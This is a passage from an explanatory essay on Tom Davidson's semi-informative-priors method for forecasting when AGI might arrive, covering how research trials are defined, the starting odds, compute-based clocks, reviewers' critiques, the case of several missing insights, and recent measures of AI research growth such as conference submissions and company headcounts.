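- φ is below 1.
- Each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of leading to AGI.

Davidson bases the claim that φ is below 1 on the twentieth-century record covered in the previous section. That record comes almost entirely from fields other than AI, so it supports the claim only if AI is not an exception.

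Davidson recognises that assigning an equal chance to each 1% rise in A is a substantial claim. One could instead assign equal chances to equal *absolute* increases in A. He prefers percentages because they express an uncertainty that spans many orders of magnitude, and because they fit his impression that impressive breakthroughs have not become more common with each successive 1% of progress.

The rest is algebra. The previous section showed that once a field's early knowledge has become negligible, A ≈ (β δ E)^(1/β). Taking logarithms gives

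ln A = (1/β) ln E + a constant

For any given β, a 1% rise in E therefore always multiplies A by the same factor, 1.01^(1/β). This raises A by 2.01% if β is 0.5 and by 0.33% if β is 3. Equal percentage steps in A have equal chances of producing AGI, so equal percentage steps in cumulative researcher-years do too.

The derivation is least reliable at the beginning of a field. The AI researchers of 1956 inherited a great deal of mathematics and the programmable computer, so the first few doublings of their effort may have raised A by less than the formula implies. Going from zero researcher-years to one would take infinitely many 1% steps, though Davidson points out that this would happen only if no one had done any earlier work. A forecaster therefore has to start the count from some positive total, and that choice affects how many trials count as having already failed.

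To apply the argument to a missing insight, a forecaster must assume that each 1% rise in A has the same chance of producing that insight. This is in one way easier to accept than the premise about AGI, because a single insight could come in one step, while AGI may require many advances in sequence. But A measures the whole field's progress, and if the insight belongs to a neglected approach, progress in the popular ones may not bring it any closer.

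### The chance per year

The premises also give the hazard rate. Let c be the chance of success per unit rise in ln A, again for small rises. A 1% rise in A raises ln A by about 0.01, so it has a chance of about c/100. Since ln A rises by 1/β for each unit rise in ln E, the chance per unit rise in ln E is c/β. This is the Pareto exponent, a. The growth rate of E is the speed at which ln E rises, so

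hazard rate = a × (growth rate of E), where a = c/β

For example, if c is 0.6 and β is 3, then a is 0.2. If cumulative effort grows at 10% a year, the hazard rate is 2% a year. Calculating from A gives the same rate, because A grows at 10%/3, or about 3.3%, a year and the hazard is 0.6 per unit of ln A.

The units of A no longer matter. For example, counting the transistors along the edge of a chip gives twice the β of counting those on its surface. With the edge count, ln A also rises half as fast, so c must be twice as large to describe the same chance of success. Because β and c both double, a is unchanged.

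The size of the field does not appear in the formula either. If two fields have failed so far and their cumulative effort is growing equally fast, they have the same hazard rate, even if one is ten times as large. The larger field does ten times as much work each year, but it has also done ten times as much work without finding its insight, which is evidence that its insight is harder to find.

If the number of researchers in a field grows by a steady percentage each year, E soon does too, so each year contains the same number of 1% steps. This is why Davidson describes his trial as a natural extension of the calendar year. If the number of researchers is constant, E grows by a smaller percentage every year. After T years, its growth rate is 1/T and the hazard rate is a/T, which is Lindy's rule when a is 1.

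The formula assumes that the forecaster knows a. In Davidson's framework the forecaster doesn't know it and lowers the estimate after each failure, as under Laplace's rule. In the version he mostly uses, if the first trial has an expected chance of 1/N, then after n failures the next trial has an expected chance of 1/(N + n), so the estimate halves after N failures. Since his trials are percentage increases in effort, this gives a long-tailed distribution over the *number of doublings* of effort that AGI will take. Applying Fallenstein and Mennen's distribution directly to researcher-years gives a long tail to the effort itself, which expresses much less doubt. With a fixed exponent, their distribution makes the next doubling always equally likely to succeed, whereas Davidson's makes it less likely to succeed each time one fails.

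### What counts as a trial

Davidson also considered two other ways to count trials using the number of researchers. One treats each researcher-year as a trial. The other counts 1% increases in the number of researchers within each calendar year, restarting each year, so the number of trials in a year is proportional to the logarithm of that year's headcount. A year with 200 researchers contains only about 15% more trials than a year with 100.

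The three definitions behave differently from one another in the fixed and growing fields described earlier. Both fields began with 100 researchers, and the number in the growing field doubles every three years.

| Definition of a trial | Fixed field, second decade | Fixed field, third decade | Growing field, second decade | Growing field, third decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39,600 | 399,000 |
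| A 1% rise in researchers within a year | 4,600 | 4,600 | 8,100 | 10,400 |
| A 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years | 70 | 41 | 242 | 233 |

The rows are not comparable with one another, because the chance attached to a single trial differs from row to row. Only the change in each row's number over time matters. Counting researcher-years ignores diminishing returns. Counting by yearly headcount allows for crowding among people working at the same time, but not for diminishing returns from one year to the next. Counting by the cumulative total allows for diminishing returns both within and between years, though Davidson notes that spreading the same work over a longer period does not increase the count.

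Davidson prefers the cumulative total mainly because it follows from Jones's equation. The headcount definition has no simple relation to that equation, although he thinks its results look plausible. The researcher-year definition would follow if φ were exactly 1, because every researcher-year would then raise A by the same percentage, but he points out that there is no evidence for that value.

Davidson adds that, with φ still below 1, the researcher-year definition would also follow if each absolute step in A had the same chance of producing AGI. This seems to be true only when φ is exactly 0. In Jones's equation, one researcher-year adds δ A^φ to the stock of knowledge, which is constant as A changes only if φ is 0. If φ is −2, so that β is 3, the first 1,000 researcher-years add as much to A as the next 7,000, and would therefore have the same chance of producing AGI if equal absolute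 steps had equal chances. If φ is 0.5, later researcher-years add more than earlier ones. The error does not affect Davidson's own derivation, and correcting it strengthens his case slightly, because both arguments for the researcher-year definition then depend on φ having one exact value.

He also objects that counting researcher-years leads to strange beliefs when a field is growing. Most of the probability is concentrated around the date when total effort reaches the amount the forecaster first guessed. AGI might then be much more likely after 50 years than after 30 or 70, which is odd for a problem of unknown difficulty. Even after a thousand years of exponentially growing effort without success, the forecaster would think success in the next year as likely as ever. As total effort grows, the estimated chance of success per researcher-year falls by the same factor that the number of researcher-years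 in the next year rises, so the two effects cancel.

The hazard formula has the same property whenever a forecaster holds the parameter *a* fixed and effort keeps growing exponentially. Davidson's complaint therefore applies to a Pareto distribution over researcher-years as well as to the definition he rejects. The complaint matters less over a few decades than over a thousand years, since no field can grow exponentially for a thousand years. Davidson notes that if AI research kept growing at its recent rate, most of the human population would soon be AI researchers.

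None of the three definitions counts growth in research effort as evidence in itself. Davidson accepts this as a drawback, because people may be joining AI research precisely because it is making impressive progress. The omission may do less harm when the aim is to date a missing insight, because investors who pay for larger language models are responding to the success of present methods, and that success is little evidence of how close anyone is to replacing them.

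The same argument can use computing power as the research input. Davidson replaces cumulative researcher-years with the largest amount of computation anyone has yet used to develop an AI system, and counts each 1% rise in that amount as a trial.

### When some steps cannot succeed

If every 1% of progress has the same chance of producing AGI, it could have arrived in 1957. Critics of the framework consider this absurd and compare AGI to the electric light bulb. No number of ancient Greek inventors could have made one. In the early nineteenth century Humphry Davy made an incandescent light that soon burned out, and many other designs followed before Thomas Edison's team produced a bulb cheap and durable enough for mass production. Edison's team tested thousands of plant fibres as filaments by trial and error, but this was a short part of the bulb's history and became worthwhile only after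 earlier inventors had supplied the necessary materials and theory.

AI research has had preconditions of its own, such as the computing power that Sutskever's neural-network researchers of the 1990s lacked. Davidson suggests that a forecaster concerned about this could start counting trials at a later date, such as 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. Failures before that date are then almost no evidence about the chances after it. He admits that the chance of success would really have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero in a particular year. Another remedy is to assume that success requires several advances instead of one, which lowers its chance in the early decades.

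A later starting date helps only if the precondition has since been met. If the insight still depends on a tool or discovery that does not yet exist, the true hazard rate today is close to zero. Discarding the early failures would then raise the forecast when it should fall.

Forecasters may also know something about where the threshold lies. Cotton-Barratt describes a project that combines a task of unknown difficulty with a routine part known to take 1,000 units of effort. The total cannot be less than 1,000, and it may well be only slightly more. AGI could be a project of this kind if engineers have to spend years developing the missing insight after someone finds it. A forecast of the insight's date would then be too early for AGI.

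Cotton-Barratt also notes that an extra $100 spent on fusion today will almost certainly not solve the problem today, because experts can see that no solution is imminent. Experts are less able to tell whether a missing insight is imminent, because an idea can come without much warning.

At the other end of the range, there may be a slow method that is sure to work. Evolution produced human intelligence, so a developer with enough computing power might in principle repeat the process. Davidson cites an estimate by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that this would take about 10^41 basic arithmetic operations. When he uses this figure, he assumes only a 50% chance of AGI by that point. The figure would put an upper limit on the computing power needed, but it does not translate into a number of researcher-years.

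Davidson warns that his framework works badly with upper limits. He imagines someone who is sure that AGI will take at least 10^20 operations, and 90% confident that it will take no more than 10^40. Because the framework's distribution has a long tail, keeping only 10% of the probability above 10^40 pushes most of the rest near the bottom of the range, which makes AGI more than 50% likely by 10^23 operations. Spreading the 90% evenly on a logarithmic scale would move the 50% point to about 10^31. Davidson therefore recommends a log-uniform distribution for anyone with a credible upper limit, as Cotton-Barratt does for problems of unknown difficulty more generally.

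### Whether research resembles repeated trials

Some critics reject treating research as a series of trials with a constant chance of success, because researchers usually learn something from a failed project, whereas a losing lottery ticket brings the buyer no closer to winning. These critics accept that each scientific paper may have a similar chance of becoming influential, but they consider reaching one goal chosen in advance a different matter. They think the first attempts at any particular invention have practically no chance, and that success becomes almost inevitable once the conditions are right.

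Defenders of the framework reply that AGI is not one particular invention, because people will give that name to whatever design works. With many possible routes, research looks more like a lottery. This defence is weaker for a missing insight, which is by definition necessary for AGI, though several versions of it might be enough.

Davidson agrees that AI research is not literally a series of independent trials, but replies that only the resulting distribution matters. In the version he mostly uses, the nth trial has a probability of about M/(M + n)² of being the one that succeeds, where M is the median number of trials that the forecaster initially expects. A forecaster can adopt this formula directly as a belief about how much effort AGI will take, without assuming that any trials take place. The formula then describes the forecaster's uncertainty about Cotton-Barratt's threshold, the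 amount of effort required, which may have been fixed all along.

This answers the objection that research is not a lottery. To someone who knows the single threshold of research effort that the light bulb required, its invention had no chance before that point and was nearly certain after it. A forecaster who did not know the threshold would still have had to spread probability over many possible dates.

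A related complaint still stands, that counting research effort ignores what people can often see of a field's progress. An engineer in the 1870s who had examined the short-lived bulbs of the day could have made a better forecast than someone who had only counted inventors. Davidson deliberately excludes such evidence because he intends his probabilities as a starting point, for forecasters to adjust according to what AI systems can do. He says the framework is of little use where progress towards the goal is easy to measure, as with the number of transistors on a chip. Forecasters trying to date a missing insight seldom have such a measure. Those who share LeCun's or Sutskever's doubts believe that the usual signs of progress, such as benchmark scores, can improve without bringing the insight any closer.

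Davidson also expects that a different family of distributions would change his results by less than a factor of two, provided the forecaster keeps the same initial view of how hard AGI is, learns as much from past failure, and expects research inputs to grow as fast. He concedes that the argument is not watertight, and lists eleven distributions he had not examined in detail. If he is right, the choice of formula matters less than the numbers that go into it. The most important of these is the chance assigned to the first trial. It cannot be derived from Jones's equation, so Davidson had to estimate it from the record of other ambitious research projects.

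## The 2021 forecast in researcher-years, for one missing insight and for several

In 2021 Davidson estimated the chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2036, given that it had not arrived by the end of 2020. He chose 2036 because in 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at more than 10%. Davidson's central estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. The forecast is for AGI, so it applies to a missing insight only if finding the insight is the hard part and engineers can build on it quickly.

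### The odds in 1956

The forecast depends most on the chance that the first trial succeeds, called the first-trial probability. When a trial is a calendar year, this is the probability that a well-informed person in 1956 should have assigned to AGI arriving within a year.

Laplace's rule sets the first-trial probability at 50% for any project. Someone applying it in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years, or 99% if they had treated each month, rather than each year, as a trial. Davidson rejects these numbers because ambitious research almost never succeeds so soon. He looked for a better first-trial probability in four groups of precedents.

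| Precedents | What Davidson took from them | Implied chance in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 |
| Other transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Higher odds for each would predict implausibly many breakthroughs | Below 1/100 |
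| Technologies that transformed work and society | History offers perhaps two cases, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians solve about one open conjecture in 170 each year | About 1/170 |

Davidson settled on 1/300, giving the most weight to the first group, although a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed. With that value, AGI had a 25% chance of arriving in the first 100 years and a 50% chance in the first 299. He calls all four arguments "fairly weak" and thinks a reasonable person's estimate could be higher or lower than his by a factor of three or more.

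The mathematical conjectures may be the best precedent for a single missing idea. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of the work, Davidson suggests that they would be a fair analogy if AGI requires a deep insight such as an algorithmic breakthrough. They imply a 6% chance of AGI by 2036 and 25% by 2100. He gives them the least weight because he doubts that solving a conjecture is much like developing AGI. That doubt matters less when estimating only when the insight will arrive. But nobody can yet state the missing insight the way mathematicians can state a conjecture they are trying to prove.

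### How much the failures since 1956 count

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + n) after n years of failure. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 such years, so the chance for 2021 was 1/364. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That leaves a 16/379, or 4.2%, chance of success.

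The 64 years without success lower this forecast only slightly, because someone who expected a wait of centuries learns little from them. If AI research had begun in 2021 with the same odds, its chance of success by 2036 would have been 16/315, or 5.1%. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures cut the 16-year chance from 94% to 20%.

Davidson concludes that the long record of failure is a good reason not to be confident that AGI is close, but a poor reason to think it almost impossible by 2036. His lowest forecasts come from pessimism about the starting odds. A first-trial probability of 1/1,000 gives a forecast of 1.5%, which would be nearly the same if the failures had never happened. Starting the count in 5000 BC lowers the 4.2% forecast only to 3.1%, because he gives less weight to centuries with slow technological progress, and the extra years then amount to just 139 trials.

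The same reasoning led him to criticise Lindy's rule, on which Alexander based his estimated waits of nine and sixteen years. Someone who sees a month-old building and guesses that it will stand for one more month has ignored how long buildings usually last. The rule works only when something has lasted so much longer than expected that its age is the main evidence left. Alexander could reply that AI has produced several large advances since 1956, so a long wait for the next one would be surprising. That reply applies to any advance of a given size, but AGI may depend on a particular one.

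### Converting researchers into years

To replace calendar years with researcher-years, Davidson needed the chance that a 1% rise in cumulative effort would produce AGI. He converted the calendar-year odds rather than looking up how many researcher-years past projects had taken, reasoning that those odds already describe a field growing at a typical rate.

He took 4.3% a year as typical growth, the average rate at which Bloom and colleagues found that the effective number of American researchers grew between 1930 and 2014. He set the odds per 1% step so that a field growing at 4.3% would have the same forecast whether progress was measured in calendar years or research effort. A faster-growing field goes through more steps each year, so it gets a higher chance.

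The calculation is easier to follow in "typical years", where one typical year is the amount of progress a field makes when its cumulative effort grows by 4.3%. A field growing at 11% completes ln(1.11)/ln(1.043), or about 2.5, typical years in each calendar year. The 64 years to 2020 then count as 159 typical years of failure, and the 16 years to 2036 as 40 further chances. The probability of success is

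future typical years / (299 + past typical years + future typical years)

which is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. The table applies the formula to the growth rates Davidson considered and reproduces his results.

| Yearly growth in researcher-years | Typical years of failure by 2020 | Typical years from 2021 to 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 45 | 11 | 3.2% |
| 4.3% | 64 | 16 | 4.2% |
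| 7% | 103 | 26 | 6.0% |
| 11% | 159 | 40 | 7.9% |
| 16% | 226 | 56 | 9.7% |
| 21% | 290 | 72 | 11% |

Growth of 21% is seven times as fast as growth of 3%, but the chance of AGI is only about 3.4 times as high, mainly because Davidson assumes the same growth rate before and after 2020. A field that has always grown at 21% has many more chances ahead of it, but it has also failed many more times, which is evidence that AGI is hard. The forecast stays below 20% at any growth rate, because at very high rates the 299 in the formula hardly matters and the result approaches 16/80, the answer from Laplace's rule.

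If growth has sped up, there are fewer past failures to count. If cumulative effort grew at 4.3% until 2020 and at 11% afterwards, the formula gives just under 10% instead of 8%, which Davidson calls a small difference. With growth of 3% before 2020 and 21% afterwards, it gives about 17% instead of 11%.

Davidson took his 11% from the AI Index, which found that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by 11.4% a year over two decades. Other sources gave growth rates from 3%, for recent growth in one count of AI publications, to 21%, for attendance at large conferences. None of these figures directly measures the number of researchers.

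The benchmark is just as uncertain. Ideally it would be the average growth rate of the projects that suggested the 1/300 in the first place, but Davidson did not have that figure. If those projects grew unusually fast, their success already reflects fast growth, and AI deserves less of a bonus for it. He also tried 8.6%, near the top of the range for individual fields, which lowers the central forecast from 8% to 5.1%. (The appendix table with these results has the wrong heading, 4.3%.)

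For a missing insight, a forecaster could start from the 1/170 annual chance that a mathematical conjecture is proved. If research effort grows 11% a year, the formula gives a probability of about 11% that the insight arrives by 2036.

Davidson's central case also implies a Pareto exponent, a, of about 0.05 at the end of 2020. This means that the next doubling of all the research ever done on AI had only about a 3.5% chance of producing AGI. Lindy's rule, applied to research effort, would set a at 1 and give that doubling a 50% chance. This difference is far larger than any disagreement about how fast the field is growing.

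### The compute clock

Davidson's third clock counts 1% increases in the computing power (compute) used to develop the largest AI system so far. To set the odds for this clock, he needed a way to convert between compute and research.

Davidson based his conversion rate between research and compute on an OpenAI study of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the compute needed to reach a given score on the ImageNet benchmark by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. If researcher-years grew at 11% a year, they roughly doubled in that time. One doubling of research therefore did about as much as five and a half doublings of compute, and Davidson used five as his central value. He noted that this might undervalue research, because research also produces new architectures, and he tried values from one to ten.

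He then had to guess how much compute developers would buy. The largest training run as of 2020, for OpenAI's GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. He assumed that the price of compute would fall a hundredfold by 2036, and considered two levels of spending on the largest run by then, $100 million and $100 billion. With the exchange rate at five, he got a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 at the lower level of spending and a 13% chance at the higher.

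He also tried setting the odds from biology, without the exchange rate.

| How Davidson set the odds | $100 million run by 2036 | $100 billion run by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Five compute doublings equal one doubling of researcher-years | 7% | 13% |
| 50% chance by the compute a brain uses in 30 years of life | 8.9% | 16% |
| 50% chance by the compute evolution used | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform, from two weeks of brain activity to evolution | 15% | 29% |

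The evolution version gives a higher forecast than the lifetime version, even though evolution used about 10^41 operations and one lifetime of learning uses about 10^24. Davidson starts the count for the evolution version only at the compute needed to run a human brain for two weeks. Developers had passed that level only recently, so few failures count against this version. The count for the lifetime version starts in 1956, and under that version AGI already had a 50% chance of arriving by about 2020, so its absence is strong evidence that AGI is difficult to build.

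The average of all eight figures is 15%, Davidson's central estimate for the compute clock. This estimate is a weaker guide to a missing insight than his 8% for researcher-years. Sutskever's examples suggest that a new idea may need little hardware at first, and the size of the largest training run is a poor measure of how many people are looking for an alternative to the method it uses.

### The combined forecast and its reviewers

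Davidson gave each of the three clocks a starting weight of 30%, and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of any rule that had made AGI likely before 2020. This produced the 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and a 20% chance by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the work, shows the chance of AGI reaching 10% around 2044 and puts the median beyond 2100.

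Two other choices affect the forecast more when effort is measured in researcher-years than in calendar years, because a fast-growing field has more failures to count. Starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the researcher-year forecast from 8% to 10%, while giving each failure twice the weight lowers it to about 6%. Davidson thought both changes were plausible and treated them as cancelling out.

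The academics who reviewed the work disagreed with Davidson mostly about method. Joe Halpern, a computer scientist, thought it was the most serious attempt at the question he had seen and found the central estimate as reasonable as any other single number, but he would not have bet money on it. He objected that a single probability cannot distinguish a coin known to be fair from one about which nothing is known. He would have kept a set of weighted forecasts and asked what decision they supported. He also expected that ten clever people could think of relevant factors Davidson had missed, such as a government hostile to AI research or a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first.

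In reply, Davidson gave an example in which the best choice depends on the decision method. Suppose that investing in AI safety research has a value of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while not investing has a value of 1 either way. Of five equally weighted forecasts, one implies that AGI is near and four that it is far off. Not investing has the higher average value, 1 compared with 0.6. But someone who wants to minimise their maximum regret should invest, because that maximum is 1 if they invest and 2 if they don't. Davidson said he had started with the simplest version of the analysis, and agreed that his results were one perspective and not a complete account.

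The economist Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers whose readers have to dig for them. Davidson's most important assumptions are the 1/300 and the 4.3%, and a reader who changes either can recalculate the researcher-year forecast in a minute. The combined 8% is harder to check because it also depends on the weights, which Davidson set by intuition.

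Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the work together, pointed out that the choice of precedents also affects how firmly to hold the starting odds. A forecaster should change the odds slowly as failures accumulate if the precedents agree with one another and closely resemble AGI, but should give failures more weight if the precedents disagree, as Davidson's do. This supports the version that gives failures more weight, and so a forecast nearer 6%. Reviewers also suggested using ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold as precedents, which would have lowered the starting odds.

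### If several insights are missing

LeCun and Sutskever each stress a different shortcoming of present AI, and both could be right. Davidson considers what happens if AGI requires several independent pieces. He treats them as capabilities, but notes that they could equally be breakthroughs. Here he returns to Laplace's rule, which gives a generous 50% chance of success in the first year, and supposes that researchers have been looking for every piece since 1956.

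| Pieces still missing in 2020 | Chance of finding all by 2036 | Chance of finding all by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 61% |
| Two | 4% | 37% |
| Three | 0.8% | 22% |
| Four | 0.2% | 14% |
| Five | 0.03% | 8% |

Each row is the chance of finding one piece, raised to the power of the number of missing pieces. If two pieces are missing, the chance of finding both by 2036 is 20% × 20%, or 4%. Extra pieces reduce the chance less over a century, because each piece then has a good chance of being found.

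These low numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the missing pieces are independent. If AGI needed 1,000 pieces and researchers had already found 997, most people would think the last three were within reach. But the calculation uses only the three failures, each 64 years long, so it still gives 0.8%. Davidson calls the assumption fairly unrealistic. It would also fail if one discovery supplied several pieces. Sutskever's better learning method, for instance, might let AI both generalise from few examples and keep learning on the job. If a single idea supplied all the missing pieces, the chance would return to 20%.

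The forecast also depends on how long researchers have been searching. If they had been looking for each of three missing pieces for only five years, Laplace's rule would give a 38% chance of finding all three by 2036, instead of 0.8%. Much of that optimism comes from the rule's implausible 50% chance of success in the first year, but a short failed search is still weaker evidence of difficulty than a long one. AI researchers have worked on some of the supposed gaps, such as continual learning in large language models, for far less time than the field has existed.

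Davidson's own forecast barely changes when he allows for several pieces, because he does not claim to know how many are still missing. He keeps the overall chance of AGI in the first 100 years at 25%, so the more pieces there are, the easier each must be. With two pieces, each has a first-trial probability of about 1/100. If the forecaster knows only that at least one of them was missing in 2020, the calendar forecast for 2036 is 5.4%, slightly above the 4.2% for a single piece. Needing two discoveries makes success unlikely in the early decades, so more of the 25% falls in later ones. Even with 100 pieces, the forecast rises only to 6.9%.

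If the forecaster instead knows that *both* pieces were missing in 2020, each has a 9% chance of being found by 2036, and the chance of finding both is 0.8%. Believing that AGI needs several insights therefore lowers the forecast only if the forecaster also has a belief about how many are still missing.

Researchers may also be unable to look for some insights until they have found others. If each insight has a known 10% chance of being found per year, one takes ten years on average. Two take about 15 years if researchers can look for both at once, and 20 if they must find one before looking for the other. Davidson simulated such a sequence, with uncertainty about how hard each step is. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI starts far below that in his basic model, rises above it after about 50 years, and stays within a factor of two of it from then on.

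The simulation changes little for the same reason as before. It accounts only for the fact that AGI has not arrived, so by 2020 there might be just one step left. Halpern thought this part of the problem deserved more attention, since a forecaster would have to set new odds after each breakthrough. That criticism is fair where people can recognise a breakthrough when it happens, but they often can't. For example, the field accepted the transformer only after others had tested it at larger scales.

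### Counting the insights already found

The Median Group, which built an interactive model of AI timelines, asked what share of the necessary insights the field has already found, a question Davidson avoided. Its model separates insights, meaning advances in understanding that let AI do more with the same resources, from growth in computing power. The group assumes that computing power alone will not be enough, which is close to the view that present methods lack something essential. It counts past insights to estimate how fast new ones arrive.

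Suppose insights have arrived at a steady rate for the 70 years since 1956 and will continue to do so. If the field has found half the insights it needs, the rest will take another 70 years. If it has found 70%, the rest will take 30 years, and if it has found 90%, about eight.

In the growth model, insights arrive at regular intervals if each one raises the stock of knowledge by the same percentage and research effort grows exponentially. Each insight takes more effort than the last, so the intervals would lengthen if the number of researchers stopped growing.

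The estimate of the share is the weak point. Nobody has a list of the insights that AGI requires, and a list of past ones depends on how large an advance must be to count. Alexander's short list of landmarks has the same problem. The method also works badly when only one insight is missing. A list of 70 insights in 70 years implies a wait of about one year for the next, but the last necessary insight is unlikely to be an average one, because people have looked for it as long as they looked for the others and have not found it.

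Davidson's framework is of little use when progress is easy to measure, which is the case Epoch AI links to the Median Group's approach. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on whether anyone can estimate the share.

### The evidence Davidson excluded

Because Davidson's isolated forecaster knows nothing about what AI has achieved, the method leaves out comparisons between AI systems and people, trends in benchmark scores, and the opinions of AI researchers. Davidson admits that his biological estimates of compute do not strictly follow this rule.

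In 2021 he expected the excluded evidence to lower the chance of AGI in the next few years. AI systems then could not run a company or do scientific research, and he thought a reader might reasonably rule out AGI before the end of 2025. That would cut his forecast for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. AGI did not arrive by the end of 2025, so his method, with its 2021 inputs, now gives 4.6%.

Forecasters who do use that evidence have moved the other way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Outperforming top experts is a higher standard than Davidson's AGI, which only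 has to match people.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a comparatively long wait, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Even his median is far earlier than Davidson's, which fell after 2100.

Someone who believes an insight is missing can discount much of the evidence behind these forecasts by arguing that present methods may keep improving without ever reaching AGI. But the AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If AI also speeds up the search for new methods, it adds to the research effort that Davidson counts. If it speeds up only the refinement of existing methods, Davidson's count would rise faster without bringing the insight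 closer.

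## How fast AI research effort is growing, and how much of it counts

Davidson's estimate that AI research grows 11% a year came from a count of papers written before AI could write them. The newest measures differ from one another far more than the ones he had. AI publications grew about 6% in 2024, submissions to one leading conference have since tripled in one year, and the computing power of AI chips sold is more than doubling every year. None of these measures shows how many people are looking for a missing insight.

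### Papers and the people who write them

The closest successor to Davidson's figure is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a later edition of the survey he used. It counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an average increase of 8.8% a year. The increase in 2024 was only 6.3%. These figures are only loosely comparable with Davidson's because the survey has since changed its database.

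The survey also counts AI authors and inventors. In 2025 the United States had 220,520, and India came next with 50,460. But these figures include no growth rate, and they leave out China, which produced at least 17.8% of AI publications in 2024.

Publication counts are a poor measure of research inside companies. Industry produced 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, and universities 68%. Among the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, the number from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, even as companies released a growing share of notable models. The most likely explanation is that companies now publish less of their best work. If so, publication counts understate the growth of research effort at the companies that have hired the most researchers.

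Machine-learning researchers submit much of their work to three conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives submission totals five years apart. For ICML, the 2025 total comes from Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* and the 2026 total from ICML (2026). ICLR (2026) gives totals for both 2025 and 2026. STOC, a theoretical computer science conference preparing for a similar surge in submissions, puts the ICLR 2027 total at 60,000.

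| Conference | Earlier submissions | Later submissions | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 18% |
| ICML | 12,107 (2025) | 24,661 (2026) | 104% |
| ICLR | 11,603 (2025) | 19,525 (2026) | 68% |
| ICLR | 19,525 (2026) | about 60,000 (2027) | about 207% |

Submissions to other conferences have also grown. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the AAAI conference received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about double the year before, from 75,000 different authors.

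The number of researchers has not tripled in a year. ICLR's submissions rose 68%, but its pool of reviewers rose 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674, and its attendance fell by a tenth, from 11,137 to 9,954. Attendance in any one year depends heavily on the location, and ICML's rose to almost 22,800 when it met in Seoul. Over a longer period, attendance at the two conferences grew at similar rates. Between 2018 and 2026, it rose about 23% a year at ICLR and 21% a year at ICML, counting people who took part online.

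ICLR's organisers attribute much of the recent rise in submissions to papers on which no author is qualified to review, which would explain part of the gap between growth in papers and growth in people. Such papers made up about 20% of submissions in 2026, and ICLR accepted them at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. The organisers add that AI can now produce "paper-shaped objects" for users who cannot verify the main claims. For 2027 they limited every author to 20 papers, and newcomers without a qualified co-author to one. ICLR still received 60,000 submissions under those limits.

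Unqualified authors cannot explain the whole rise, though. Excluding the 20% of papers without a qualified author leaves about 15,600 for 2026. That is 35% more than all submissions in 2025, so papers with a qualified author grew by at least that much. Some of this growth may be real research, and some may be experienced people using AI to write more papers each.

There is direct evidence of hollow papers. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with unfinished or suspect results. One describes its own results as simulated placeholders that somebody should replace with real ones. The journal TMLR reports that an editor invited the authors of ten submissions headed for rejection to discuss their work, and most could not answer basic or technical questions about it. Twenty papers out of 60,000 prove little about the average, and the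 editor chose papers that were already failing. But organisers who see all the submissions have reached a similar view. arXiv, the largest server for unreviewed papers, has capped how many each person may submit, as the journalist Frances Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*

Authors withdrew 5,042 submissions to ICLR 2026, about 26% of the total. Paper Copilot's figures show almost exactly the same proportion the year before, so the high withdrawal rate is not a sign of decline. However, rejections without review rose from about 1% of submissions to nearly 5%.

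A forecaster who wants a headcount should therefore use submissions only up to about 2024, or use reviewers and attendance instead. Those measures suggest growth of around 20% a year, while publications suggest 6% to 9%. Davidson's 11% falls between these estimates, though it is probably low for the last few years.

### Staff, money and chips

The leading companies have grown much faster than the field. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that it had about 4,500, which implies that its staff more than doubled each year on average. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026. These figures include salespeople, lawyers and support staff, and OpenAI does not publish a regular count of its researchers. A company can also grow by hiring researchers from universities or rivals, which doesn't increase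 the number of people in the field.

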